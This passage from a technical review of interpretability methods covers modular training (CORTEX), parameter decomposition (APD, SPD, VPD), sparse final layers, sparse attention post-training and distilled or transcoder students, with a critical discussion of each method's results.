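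- *Spectral-MoE* (2026) also changes the assignment during training. In a conversion of Llama-2-7B that uses 25% of each feed-forward layer, neurons kept moving between experts from one training step to the next, so the router had to keep adapting.

ExpertWeaver's groups are the easiest of these to interpret as a description of the original model, because they come directly from that model's activations. When the assignment is learned, the groups also depend on the training objective, and on when training stops if many neurons are still moving between groups at that point. Finding out whether any of these experts has a function would require a removal test, like those for separate abilities.

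### Training a dense model to specialise

In *CORTEX*, Meng, Tang and Wong (2026) ran such a removal test on models they had trained to specialise. Their method creates modules inside a dense model but doesn't activate them separately. It has no router and uses every weight in every calculation, so the modules save no computation.

CORTEX divides the weight matrices into small groups, each covering one attention head or 128 feed-forward neurons. The training data is labelled with six domains, and each group has adjustable shares in one common module and six specialised ones. If the gradients from all domains point in similar directions, the group's share in the common module grows. If one domain has a large gradient that points away from the others, the group's share in that domain's module grows.

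These shares then control how much the group learns from each domain:

change in weights = −η × sum over domains k of πₖ × (s₀ + sₖ) × Gₖ

Here η is the learning rate, πₖ is the domain's share of the data, Gₖ is its gradient, and s₀ and sₖ are the group's shares in the common module and in the module for domain k. A group with a share of 0.1 in the common module and 0.9 in the legal module receives the full gradient from legal text but only a tenth of the gradient from each other domain, so training pushes it to specialise in law.

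Meng and colleagues tested a small model on six artificial tasks, such as reversing a sequence and adding numbers, and trained two existing Qwen3 models further on general text, code, mathematics, biomedicine, law and reasoning. They removed each specialised module by subtracting its share of the weights. The table gives the resulting average increase in prediction loss, in nats. The control models used the same training rule with fixed random shares.

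| Model | Random shares: matching domain | Random shares: other domains | CORTEX: matching domain | CORTEX: other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | 0.010 | 0.009 | 0.190 | 0.006 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.037 | 0.011 | 0.156 | 0.011 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.030 | 0.010 | 0.166 | 0.006 |

The modules are clearly selective, but removing one from Qwen3-8B reduces the probability of the right token in its domain by only about 14% on average. Much of what the model needs for each domain must lie outside that domain's module. Armstrong and colleagues found far larger effects when they removed language neurons from ordinary models, although the domains and removal methods were different.

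In a stricter control, Meng and colleagues shuffled the shares in the trained models while keeping the overall size of the removed weights the same. The difference between the damage to the matching domain and the damage to the others fell from 0.184 to 0.055 in the small model and from 0.145 to 0.043 in Qwen3-8B. A random assignment should give an average difference near zero, because removing a module would be no more likely to harm its own domain than any other. The shuffled modules may have kept some information about the domains, such as how large each module was or which layers it occupied, but the learned assignment still accounts for most of the selectivity.

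Specialisation didn't make the models worse. Qwen3-8B's average loss across the six domains was 1.730 with CORTEX and 1.868 after ordinary training on the same data. The domain labels and the update rule created at least some of the division, but the gradients that guided it came from an already trained model, so some groups may have favoured one domain from the start. Removing the same groups from the Qwen3 models before CORTEX training would show how much of the selectivity was already there.

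## Rewriting the weights as a sum of simple parts

The modules, clusters and experts in the earlier sections consist of whole weights, neurons or attention heads. This is a problem if the network uses superposition, because one neuron then serves several computations, each of which uses many neurons. Parameter decomposition rewrites the trained weights as a sum of parts, so several parts can share a weight and each part can contribute to many weights. It looks for a sum in which the network needs only a few parts on any one input.

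### One matrix, two parts

Here is a layer that turns two inputs, x1 and x2, into the outputs 3x1 + x2 and x1 + 3x2. Its weight matrix has the rows (3, 1) and (1, 3), which are the sum of these two parts:

| Part | First row | Second row | What it reads | What it writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | x1 + x2 | That number × (2, 2) |
| B | 1, −1 | −1, 1 | x1 − x2 | That number × (1, −1) |

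Both are rank-one matrices, the simplest kind. Each can be written as u vᵀ, where u and v are directions. It takes the dot product of its input with v and multiplies u by the result.

On the input (1, 1), part A gives (4, 4) and part B gives (0, 0). On (1, −1), A gives (0, 0) and B gives (2, −2). If the data contains only multiples of these two inputs, the layer needs only one part for each input, even though it always uses all four weights.

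The same matrix is also the sum of its two columns, one acting on x1 and the other on x2. The input (1, 1) needs both parts. But if the data consisted of (1, 0) and (0, 1), each input would need only one column, while it would need both A and B. The best decomposition therefore depends on the data as well as the weights.

### From whole-network components to rank-one parts

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced the approach with attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). APD treats all of a network's weights as one long list of numbers, and each component is a list of the same length. A component can therefore cover several layers, which would be useful if a model stored the fact that the sky is blue in neurons scattered across them.

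For each batch of inputs, APD uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects each output. It keeps the components with the highest estimates and runs the network with only those. Training reduces three quantities:

- the difference between the sum of all the components and the original weights
- the difference between the outputs of the reduced network and the original
- the approximate rank of the active components, meaning the number of rank-one matrices needed to build them

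In some experiments, Braun and colleagues also matched some of the activations inside the network, because components could otherwise produce the right output by a different computation. They tested APD on three toy networks with known mechanisms. One used superposition, one computed more functions than it had neurons, and one spread its functions over several layers. APD recovered the mechanisms with small errors.

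The method is hard to use on larger networks. Every component takes as much memory as the whole network, researchers have to guess how many components an input needs, and gradient-based estimates of what would happen if a component were missing can be wrong. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) addressed all three problems. Its method, SPD, splits each matrix separately into rank-one parts called subcomponents. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which leaves room for computations in superposition.

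SPD also replaces the gradient estimates with a definition based on removal. A part's causal importance, g, is 0 on an input if one can remove any amount of the part without changing the output, and 1 if one can't remove any of it. Small extra networks learn to predict g. During training, SPD multiplies each part by a mask:

mask = g + (1 − g) × r

Here r is a random number between 0 and 1. A part with an importance of 1 always runs at full strength, while a part with an importance of 0 can run at any strength. Training penalises changes in the network's output and high importance values. Without the second penalty, SPD could reproduce the output perfectly by giving every part an importance of 1.

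SPD recovered the mechanisms in the toy networks used for APD and in two harder ones that APD struggled with. In all of these networks, the researchers already knew which rank-one parts belonged together.

### Why every combination matters

The three-unit network, which outputs h1 + h2 − h3, shows what this definition excludes. An ordinary mask can keep h1 alone. But if the parts that carry h2 and h3 both have an importance of 0, SPD runs them at independent strengths r2 and r3, so the output becomes:

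(1 + r2 − r3) × ReLU(x)

If x is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4, the mean squared error averages 1 over random strengths and reaches 6 when r2 is 1 and r3 is 0. Two parts that only cancel each other therefore can't both count as unimportant.

Random strengths are a weak test when there are many parts. Suppose a network has 10,000 supposedly unneeded parts, and half of them raise an output by 0.001 each while the other half lower it by the same amount. Random strengths typically shift the output by about 0.03. Keeping all the parts that raise it and removing the rest shifts it by 5, but random sampling would almost never produce that combination.

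For this reason, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues added an adversary to SPD in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) and called the result adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD. The adversary is an optimiser that adjusts r to make the output as wrong as possible. They found that an adversary could make the output worse than random guessing in decompositions trained without one.

The requirement also excludes a decomposition that merely memorises the data. Such a decomposition could have a separate part for every training input, which gives the right output on that input and is marked as unimportant on all others. Running only the important part would reproduce every answer without describing how the network works. But switching on some of the unimportant parts as well would make the answers wrong, so this decomposition fails the requirement.

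But an unrestricted adversary would make the test too strict, a problem the reader of the replication also raised about ordinary masks. In a network with superposition, the adversary could exploit the small amounts of noise that unused circuits add. When evaluating a decomposition, Bushnaq and colleagues therefore make the adversary use the same strengths for every text in a batch, so it has to find faults that recur across texts.

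More than one decomposition can get a perfect score against the adversary. In the three-unit network, both groupings from the first section get one if the cancelling pair forms a single part, because that part contributes zero at any strength.

### How VPD trains the parts

VPD writes each weight matrix W as:

W = sum over parts c of u_c v_cᵀ + Δ

The remainder, Δ, is the difference between the original weights and the sum of the rank-one parts, so including it makes the sum exact. Its importance is always 0, so the network should work at any strength of Δ.

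A single transformer predicts the importance of all the parts. It receives the activations entering every decomposed matrix, and it can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones. Its reported dimensions imply about 540 million weights, roughly eight times as many as the language model that Bushnaq and colleagues used it to explain.

The loss has five terms:

| Term | What it penalises |
|---|---|
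| Adversarial reconstruction | Changes in the model's output at the worst strengths the adversary finds |
| Random reconstruction | Changes in the output at random strengths |
| Importance | The sum of gᵖ over all parts and tokens |
| Frequency | Parts that are important on many tokens |
| Remainder | The squared size of Δ |

KL divergence measures the changes in output. The exponent p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training, so the importance term becomes more like a count of the important parts.

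The frequency term is there because two unrelated computations can sometimes fit into one rank-one matrix. If a part has an importance of 1 on s tokens in a batch and 0 on the rest, the term is proportional to:

s × log₂(1 + s)

For a part that is important on four tokens, this is 9.3. Splitting it into two parts that are each important on two tokens lowers the total to 6.3. The importance term is 4 either way, so it doesn't favor the split.

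### Results on a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues trained a four-layer language model with 67 million weights and decomposed its 24 attention and MLP matrices, leaving out the word embeddings. They allowed 38,912 parts, of which 9,972 were in use at the end of training. On average, 205 parts per token had an importance above 0.

The table shows how well the model predicts text with different parts switched on. The last column gives the share of its training compute that the original model had used when it predicted equally well. Every row except the first leaves out the remainder.

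| What runs | Prediction loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important parts, with the rest at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only parts with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only parts with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The parts add up almost exactly to the original model, but the ones marked as important don't fully account for its predictions. Running the parts marked as unneeded at random strengths lowers the loss from 2.94 to 2.84, so some of them must be useful.

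The gap is larger when an adversary chooses the strengths. After 20 steps of searching, its choices changed the output by a KL divergence of 0.83, which rose to 3.84 after 80 steps and 25.3 after 160. A model that gave every token the same probability would score only about 8, so some combinations of the supposedly unneeded parts can still wreck the model's output. Bushnaq and colleagues don't want complete robustness, because some of these failures may exploit harmless noise. They expect much more robustness is possible but don't know how much is enough.

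They also compared VPD with transcoders, which are sparse replacements for a model's MLPs. When they replaced all four MLPs, VPD damaged the model less than transcoders trained in the usual way with a similar number of active units, under all three ways of counting sparsity. The advantage disappeared when they trained the transcoders, like VPD, to match the model's final output. The best of these transcoders raised the prediction loss by 0.18, compared with 0.32 to 0.42 for VPD.

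But those transcoders worked well only under the conditions they were trained for. Transcoders trained on the original model's activations raised the loss by 2.9 to 3.5 when all four were used together and each received the errors of the earlier ones. Transcoders trained with those errors did badly without them, which suggests they had learned to compensate for one another. VPD's results hardly changed between conditions. This is good evidence that its parts depend less on a particular test setup, though it doesn't show that they are the original model's natural units.

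Bushnaq and colleagues tested interpretability by showing a language model several texts that activated a part and one that didn't, and asking it to pick out the odd one. VPD's parts scored about as well as ordinary transcoders and better than transcoders trained on the final output. However, these scores exclude importances below 0.1, which drastically improved VPD's results. Bushnaq and colleagues justify the cut-off by pointing out that it barely affects the model's predictions. The test also measures whether a part responds to similar texts, not whether anyone understands what it does.

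VPD used about 6,500 to 7,000 parts at every limit tested, from half to four times the original, while transcoders used nearly all the units they were given. (The count of 9,972 for the main decomposition presumably reflects a different cut-off for counting a part as in use.) The number of parts therefore seems to depend on the model and the training objective, not on the dictionary size the researcher chooses.

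### Attention spread over several heads

An attention head decides where to look by comparing a query, computed from the current token, with a key from each available token. The matrices that produce queries and keys cover all the heads in a layer, so one rank-one part can act in several heads at once. VPD splits the score that a head gives token s when processing token t into contributions from pairs of parts:

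score = sum over query parts c and key parts k of a_c(t) × S(c, k) × a_k(s)

Here a_c(t) and a_k(s) measure how strongly the two tokens activate the parts. S(c, k) is a fixed number for each head and each distance between the tokens.

In the model's second layer, one query part and one key part are important on nearly every token, and together they direct attention to recent tokens. One head does this most strongly, but both parts have substantial weights in other heads. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the query part, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in all the heads that had attended to them. Removing any other query part in the layer had no noticeable effect on this behaviour. A search that keeps or removes whole heads would have split this mechanism across several heads.

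The same query part also interacts with a key part for punctuation, brackets and line breaks. Through this pairing, some heads attend to nearby boundaries in the text and others to more distant ones. A rarer query part responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems" and attends to an earlier "it" or "there". This part acts mainly in one head and more weakly in another, and it sometimes connects the verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

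These examples come from a layer that may be unusually hard to decompose. VPD uses only 848 parts there, compared with 1,943 to 3,709 in the other layers, and Bushnaq and colleagues suspect the layer's decomposition is somewhat pathological. The removal experiment is still direct evidence about the original model's attention to recent tokens.

### Circuits for a pronoun and a bracket

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. To find the circuit for this prediction, Bushnaq and colleagues kept the parts fixed and trained new importance values for this prompt alone. They did this once with an ordinary mask and once with random and adversarial strengths. The probabilities of "her" were:

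| Training | Parts in the circuit | All other parts removed | Others at random strengths | Others at adversarial strengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mask | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | Below 0.0005 |
| Random and adversarial | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The six-part circuit is easy to interpret. Four parts carry information about femaleness from "princess" to "lost", and the other two respond to the verb and make a pronoun more likely. The circuit also predicts "her" when "lady" replaces "princess". Removing one of the four parts from the full model changes its top prediction to "his", so the circuit includes something the model uses. But it leaves out parts that keep other predictions from ranking first. Bushnaq and colleagues warn that circuits found with ordinary masks in other papers probably have the same fault.

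They also treat it as a sign of unfaithfulness when a circuit outperforms the original model. By that standard the larger circuit is suspect too, because without the other parts it gives "her" a probability of 1.000, compared with the model's 0.586. Both circuits were rewarded for predicting "her", not for matching the model's probability.

The circuit for "his" after "The prince lost" has 160 parts, 95 of which also appear at the same position in the princess circuit. The corresponding six-part circuit is less specific to gender and predicts "his" even on the princess prompt. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that the model predicts a male pronoun by default unless other parts override it.

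The bracket circuit is a better comparison of the two kinds of mask. After "< u , v", the model gives ">" a probability of 0.547. Training with the adversary found a circuit of 158 parts, while an ordinary mask found only 14. In the larger circuit, parts in the second and third layers carry information about the opening bracket to the current token. The third layer partly depends on the second's output, so the two work in sequence as well as in parallel.

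Removing the second layer's attention outputs at the last token from the full model lowered the probability of ">" to 0.015. Removing them from the 158-part circuit lowered it to 0.021 when the other parts ran at adversarial strengths, but left it near 1.000 when the other parts were absent. The close match in the adversarial test is stronger evidence for the circuit than its ability to predict ">", though it comes from only one intervention on one prompt.

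Neither large circuit is fully explained. The graphs show how strongly one part influences another on a particular prompt, but one can't calculate the model's output from them.

### Editing a part by hand

If we know what a part does, changing it should change the model's behaviour predictably. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this with emoticons such as ":)". They found a part in the third layer's MLP that responds to the first character of an emoticon but not to the same character elsewhere. They kept the direction it reads and replaced the direction it writes with one that favours the letter "o". The model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces, such as ":o".

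An alternative to this hand edit is LoRA, a common method that trains a small low-rank change to a weight matrix. With 947 training examples, LoRA had fewer side effects than the hand edit, both near the emoticons and in other text. With only 10, it still had fewer near the emoticons but more elsewhere. The hand edit needed no training examples beyond those used for the decomposition.

Bushnaq and colleagues call the example cherry-picked because they chose a task for which the model had a few specialised parts. The edit shows that this part affects emoticons in the original model, but not that most parts are as easy to edit or that VPD is a better editing method than ordinary training.

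### Cost, simplicity and repeatability

VPD takes a lot of compute for such a small model. The decomposition used about 13 billion tokens of text, a quarter as many as the original training, and each step also used the much larger importance network and updated the adversary several times. A new model usually needs new settings, especially for the importance penalty and the two learning rates. Whether the method will work on models hundreds or thousands of times larger is an open question.

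It is also unclear what should count as a simple part. A rank-one matrix has simple weights, but it can feed thousands of neurons whose responses depend on the other active parts. Bushnaq and colleagues roughly estimated these interactions and found that most were small, though some parts interact with nearly everything. They say they have no principled general measure of a part's simplicity. Rank and frequency stand in for one, and other choices could produce different parts.

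Repeating the decomposition with another random seed also changes the result. For each part in one run, Bushnaq and colleagues found the most similar part in another. The average cosine similarity was 0.52 for the directions the parts read, 0.48 for the directions they write, and 0.28 for the complete rank-one matrices. Untrained parts scored 0.13, 0.13 and 0.01, so the runs have something in common. But ordinary transcoders were more repeatable, at 0.81 when each replaces one MLP and 0.61 when they write to several layers.

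The runs may differ because training hadn't found the best decomposition, or because many decompositions are equally good, as in the three-unit network. Bushnaq and colleagues say that treating the parts as "ground truth" mechanisms assumes that such mechanisms exist in real networks, and that there may instead be many faithful decompositions. A part could then describe the original model accurately without being one of its uniquely correct pieces.

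Comparing the decompositions' predictions would be a better test than comparing only their directions. If two runs use different parts but correctly predict the same effects of removing or editing weights in the original model, they may differ mostly in how they describe the model. If their predictions differ, at least one of them misrepresents the model.

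## Training a finished model further so that its attention becomes sparse

Parameter decomposition describes a network's trained weights without changing them. Another option is to train the network further to make it sparse. In the mildest case, researchers retrain only the last layer.

### Retraining only the final layer

A classifier usually ends with a linear layer, which multiplies each feature from the previous layer by a weight and adds up the results to get a score for each class. In ResNet-50, each ImageNet class draws on 2,048 features, too many for a person to inspect. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, kept all the earlier layers fixed and fitted a new final layer with a penalty called the elastic net:

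loss = prediction error + λ × (α × sum of absolute weights + (1 − α)/2 × sum of squared weights)

Penalizing the weights' absolute values pushes many of them to exactly zero, while penalizing their squares shrinks large weights and makes the choice between similar features more stable. Wong and colleagues fitted layers with different values of λ, from empty to fully dense, and chose the sparsest one whose accuracy was within 5% of the best. On ImageNet, about 20 features per class were enough for an accurate classifier.

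They then tested how much each layer depends on its most heavily weighted features, using the top 10 for ImageNet and the top 5 for a version of BERT that judges whether film reviews are positive:

| Final layer | All features | Only the top features | All except the top features |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, original | 74.0% | 58.5% | 55.2% |
| ImageNet, sparse | 72.2% | 69.8% | 10.8% |
| Reviews, original | 91.5% | 53.1% | 91.3% |
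| Reviews, sparse | 90.4% | 90.4% | 50.9% |

On the reviews, the original layer's top five features alone do little better than guessing, and its accuracy barely depends on them. The sparse layer gets all its accuracy from five features. Both layers take the same features as input, so the original network already contained enough information for a five-feature classifier, but it took the new training to produce a final layer that relied on so few.

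The sparse layer was also easier to understand. Wong and colleagues showed people pictures of five features that a layer uses for an unnamed class, along with their weights, and asked them which of three photographs the network would rate most likely to belong to that class. People were right 63% of the time for the sparse layer and 36% for the original, compared with 33% for guessing. However, people who saw the sparse layer were predicting the sparse network's ratings, so the 63% measures how well they understood the sparse version.

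One result concerns a bias that the original model was already known to have. The model, a BERT model for detecting toxic comments, treated mentions of religions, nationalities and sexual identities as signs of toxicity. This bias was easy to see in the features when the final layer was sparse, but less apparent in the features that the original final layer weighted most.

Wong and colleagues also examined a version trained to remove the bias, and found that it treated words like "christianity" as evidence against toxicity. In their examples, adding "christianity" to three toxic comments lowered the scores from 0.51 or 0.52 to between 0.45 and 0.49, below the 0.5 threshold. But they ran this check with the sparse layer, on comments that barely counted as toxic to begin with. Showing that the original had this bias too would require the same check with the original layer.

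### A gate on every attention edge

In *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2026) go much further, retraining whole language models so that each token draws on very few others. They define an edge as a pair of tokens in one attention head, where the first can receive information from the second.

Ordinary attention has no missing edges, because a function called softmax turns every score, the dot product of a query q and a key k, into a positive number. Penalising these numbers could make most of them tiny, but some information would still pass along every edge. Draye and colleagues therefore give each edge a gate A, which is exactly 0 or 1:

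Aᵢⱼ = 1 with probability σ(qᵢ · kⱼ), and 0 otherwise

output for token i = sum over tokens j of Aᵢⱼ × (softmax weight)ᵢⱼ × vⱼ

Here σ is the sigmoid and vⱼ is the information that token j supplies. Training is meant to reduce the expected number of edges, which is the sum of σ(qᵢ · kⱼ) over all pairs of tokens.

Suppose a token's scores for three available tokens are 4, 1 and −3. If softmax divides the scores by a constant of 2, the attention weights are 0.80, 0.18 and 0.02. The gates open with probabilities of 0.98, 0.73 and 0.05, so the expected number of edges is their sum, 1.76. If only the first gate opens, the head passes on only the first token's information, still weighted by 0.80, because the remaining weights are not rescaled to sum to one.

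Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, while the gates depend on their actual values. Subtracting 10 from all three scores would leave the attention weights unchanged but keep all three gates closed more than 99% of the time. The gates can therefore turn a head off for a token, which isn't possible with an ordinary head.

Unlike the masks that researchers train to isolate one behaviour, these gates depend on the input and have no trainable parameters of their own. Closing a gate requires changing the query or the key, which means changing the model's weights or the activations that reach the head. The method therefore can't make attention sparse without changing the original computation.

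Even adding the gates disturbs the model, because an edge with a score of zero is open only half the time. Draye and colleagues considered adding a constant to keep the gates open at first, but found it unnecessary because the models recovered their performance within a few training steps.

### Fixing the loss instead of the penalty

Mask training usually puts a fixed price on each open gate, and researchers have to find a suitable price by trial and error. Draye and colleagues instead choose the highest prediction loss they will accept, τ, and look for the fewest edges that meet it:

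minimise the expected number of edges, subject to prediction loss ≤ τ

To solve this, they alternate between two kinds of update to the following quantity:

expected number of edges + λ × (prediction loss − τ)

One update changes the model's weights to lower the quantity, and the other changes λ to raise it. In this formula, λ weights the error rather than the number of open gates. When the loss is above τ, λ grows and training concentrates on accuracy. When the loss is below τ, λ shrinks and training removes more edges. When the larger model was being trained, the loss jumped after about 100,000 steps, and the pressure for sparsity automatically eased until the model recovered.

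The choice of τ still matters. A strict limit can slow training down, while a looser one speeds it up but may cost performance.

Draye and colleagues also add a distillation loss, which penalises the KL divergence between the original model's predictions and the sparse model's. They found that this made training more stable, and they say it ensures that the model's behaviour stays the same. The loss applies only to the outputs, so the attention inside the model can still change.

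### How sparse the models became

The further training took 7 days for GPT-2 and 14 days for OLMo-7B, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, with one graphics processor per model.

| | GPT-2 | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 124 million | 7 billion |
| Length of each training text | 64 tokens | 512 tokens |
| What training changed | All weights | Low-rank additions to the attention and MLP matrices |
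| Training steps | 1.2 million | 400,000 |
| Loss before | 3.48 | 2.24 |
| Highest acceptable loss (τ) | 3.50 | 2.29 |
| Loss after | 3.501 | 2.287 |
| Active edges | 0.22% | 0.44% |

The sparse models' losses are slightly higher than the originals'. On average, the probability of the right token fell by about 2% in GPT-2 and 5% in OLMo. OLMo kept most of its performance on standard benchmarks.

The percentages of active edges are hard to compare because they depend on the length of the text. In a 64-token text, each head has 2,080 possible edges if we count only those from a token to itself or an earlier token. GPT-2's 0.22% is fewer than five of these, or about one for every 14 tokens. In a 512-token text, each head has 131,328 possible edges, and OLMo's 0.44% is about one per token. GPT-2 therefore became far sparser than the percentages suggest when compared with OLMo. Many of its heads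 must have no active edges for most tokens.

These comparisons are also between a model with a lot of extra training and one with none. An ordinary copy of GPT-2 trained for the same 1.2 million steps might have reached a loss below 3.48, in which case sparsity hurts performance more than it appears to.

In a preliminary experiment, Draye and colleagues trained both a dense and a sparse version of LLaMA 3.2 1B on 5 billion tokens, with texts of up to 8,192 tokens, and the two reached a similar loss. On two tests of finding information hidden in a long text, the dense version scored 91.8% and 92.5%, and the sparse one 91.9% and 92.2%. About 0.4% of the sparse version's edges were active, but at the full length of 8,192 tokens that would still be about 16 per token in each head. This is good evidence that the method can preserve performance, though not with attention as sparse as GPT-2's.

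### Smaller circuits

The purpose of all this is to make circuits easier to find. Draye and colleagues compared the circuits for several tasks before and after the extra training:

- **Copying.** The prompt is a string of 18 letters, a comma, and the same string without its last letter, which the model has to supply.
- **Indirect object.** After "Then, Mary and John went to the park. Mary gave a ball to", the right answer is "John". OLMo received longer versions, with several clauses of background before the names mattered.
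- **Greater than.** After "The demonstrations lasted from the year 1363 to 13", any number from 64 to 99 is right. Only GPT-2 did this task.
- **Docstring.** OLMo had to fill in the name of an argument in the written description of a Python function.

Draye and colleagues paired each prompt with an altered version, such as one in which the demonstrations began in 1301. They replaced the activation of one head or edge at a time with its activation on the altered prompt, and ranked the heads or edges by how much this reduced the model's preference for the right answer. They then kept the top-ranked ones, froze the rest at zero or at their average, and counted how many they needed to keep to preserve 90% of that preference. For each model, they reported results from whichever freezing method gave the smaller circuits.

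Across the tasks, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer edges. The difference in heads was larger in one copying example, where sparse GPT-2 needed 9 and the original needed 61. Barez and colleagues describe the usual mechanism for copying in a small transformer. One head writes information about each token into the position after it, and a later head, the induction head, uses this to find what followed the current token the last time it appeared. Most of the nine heads in sparse GPT-2 had attention patterns that were easy to recognise as this kind of copying, with each token attending to a single earlier one at a fixed distance.

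Some of the difference may come from the search method. If a head in the original model has a backup, removing that head alone changes little, so it ranks low even if the pair is important. The search must then keep many parts to reach 90%. A trained mask, which can close several gates together, might find smaller circuits in the original models. The ratios show that a simple search works better on the sparse models, but they may overstate how much simpler the mechanisms are.

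Sparse attention also simplified attribution graphs, which show how a model's features affect one another. Draye and colleagues built these graphs for both versions of GPT-2 using cross-layer transcoders, which are sparse replacements for MLPs that can write to several later layers. Effects between tokens must pass through attention, and in an ordinary model one effect may be spread over dozens of heads. Accounting for 90% of a typical effect took 16.1 times fewer token pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads in sparse GPT-2. Each graph also took minutes to compute instead of hours, because closed edges contribute exactly zero and can be skipped.

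For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", they traced how features for "large" raise the score of "small". Five heads carried 80% of the effect in the sparse model, while the original needed more than forty. All five moved information directly from the word "large" to the last token. In the head they examined most closely, the match between query and key came from features for quotation marks at the last token and features for "large" and "opposite" at the "large" token. This account is much more complete than a list of forty heads, but it describes the sparse model and not necessarily the original.

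### Redundant edges or a new algorithm

Draye and colleagues conclude that much of the computation in ordinary attention is redundant, and describe sparsity as a way of "surfacing the minimal functional backbone underlying model behaviour". This suggests that the original model already used the sparse mechanism, but useless edges hid it. Alternatively, the original may have used many of those edges, and training replaced its method with a simpler one.

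Equal loss doesn't show which of these explanations is correct. The original three-unit network gave wrong answers without its third unit, but further training made that unit unnecessary without changing the network's output. So a connection that a retrained model doesn't need may still have been essential to the original.

Draye and colleagues' introductory example fits the rival explanation, because the penalty led to a different algorithm for the same task. They trained two small transformers to add two-digit numbers, one of them with a penalty on edges. Both got the sums right, but the ordinary one spread information about each digit across all the tokens, while the sparse one matched up the digits in its first layer and used its second to handle a carried 1 only when there was one. Both networks were trained from scratch, however, so the example doesn't show what happens when training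 starts from a finished model.

For GPT-2, the paper directly compares the most important heads before and after the sparsity training, and finds that about 40% to 50% are the same on the indirect-object and greater-than tasks. It interprets this as a sign that part of the original circuit survived, but the strength of that evidence depends on how many heads were compared, which the paper doesn't state. GPT-2 has 144 heads, so two random sets of 61 would share about 42% of their members on average, while two sets of 9 would share about 6%.

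The overlap between edges was much smaller. For each head, Draye and colleagues compared the edges that remained active in the sparse model with the same number of the strongest edges in the original. Only 5% to 10% matched, compared with 2% to 5% for randomly paired heads. If training had simply deleted the weakest edges, the match would have been close to 100%. They acknowledge that the training creates a new organisation instead of only removing unimportant edges, and add that preserving the original circuit was never their goal. That is reasonable if the aim is a more readable model, but a new organisation is hard to reconcile with the idea of a backbone that was there all along.

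The low match between edges may still overstate the change. In the original GPT-2, many heads direct much of their attention to the first token of the text, especially in later layers. In the sparse version, this almost disappears after the first three layers. A likely reason is that ordinary attention weights have to sum to one, so a head with nothing to contribute has to put its attention somewhere, whereas a gated head can switch off. An original head's strongest edges may therefore carry little information, while the useful ones rank lower. Losing these edges would fit the redundancy explanation well. Ranking the original's edges by their effect on the output would make the comparison fairer.

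Several other experiments could help separate the two explanations. One could keep only the most important 0.22% of edges in the original GPT-2, without any training, and measure the loss. If the loss hardly rose, the other edges were redundant. One could also compare circuits in the dense and sparse versions of LLaMA, which had the same amount of extra training, to see how much of the change comes from training in general. The most direct test would be to remove the nine copying heads from the original GPT-2. If they were already its main copying mechanism, removing them should damage copying far more than removing nine random heads.

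## Training a weight-sparse student to stand in for a dense network

Researchers can leave the original network unchanged and train a second, sparse network to imitate it. This student has its own weights, so people can learn about the original from it only if the two compute their answers in similar ways. Earlier work on training small networks to copy large ones gives some idea of how hard that is.

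### Matching accuracy without matching predictions

Knowledge distillation trains a student on the output probabilities of an existing network, its teacher. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) measured how often student and teacher choose the same class. In the paper's simplest tests, the student had the same architecture as its teacher, so a perfect copy was possible. On handwritten digits, a small student agreed with its teacher on over 99% of test images. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, a ResNet-56 student agreed with its teacher on less than 80%, even with synthetic images added to the training data.

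Agreement figures like these need a control, because two accurate networks will often agree even if neither imitates the other. A network with 75% accuracy and one with 95% must agree on at least 70% of inputs. Stanton and colleagues therefore trained other students on a different teacher and compared their predictions with the first teacher's. When each teacher combined several networks, these students often agreed with the first teacher nearly as much as its own student did.

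The main obstacle was training the student. A ResNet-20 student agreed with its teacher on only 79% of its own training images, and on 83% after about 17 times as many passes through the data. Agreement reached nearly 100% when the student's starting weights were a mixture containing 37.5% of the teacher's trained weights, but not when they contained 25% or less. Starting from the teacher's initial weights, before training, didn't affect agreement. A sparse student can't stay close to the teacher's trained weights because nearly all of its own have to be zero.

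*Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) still finds that students never agree completely with their teachers. For language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports that distillation makes students match their teachers more closely than ordinary fine-tuning does, but that closer agreement does not reliably come with better task performance. A student's accuracy therefore does not reliably show whether it can stand in for the original network.

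### Imitating one layer at a time

A transcoder, the subject of *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), is a sparse student trained to predict a single MLP's output from its input. It usually has many more units than the MLP has neurons, but only a few are active on each token. Each unit, or feature, responds to one direction in the input and adds another to the output. The rest of the model is unchanged.

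Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* that many transcoder features are close copies of single neurons. They call a feature a neuron feature if the directions it reads from and writes to both closely match those of one neuron. In 13 published transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, neuron features made up a small share of the dictionary but accounted for roughly half of all feature activity in late layers.

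There was also much stronger evidence that the neuron features described the original network. In a transcoder with about 32,000 features, 94% of the neuron features reappeared when training started from another random seed, compared with about 9% of the other features. Neuron features also accounted for most of the similarity in how the transcoder's and the MLP's outputs respond to small changes in the input. In the largest transcoder, with a million features, slightly more than half of the recurring features were not neuron features, so Shabalin and Piotrowski overstate the result when they say that only neuron features recur. Still, only about 1% of the other features in that transcoder recurred.

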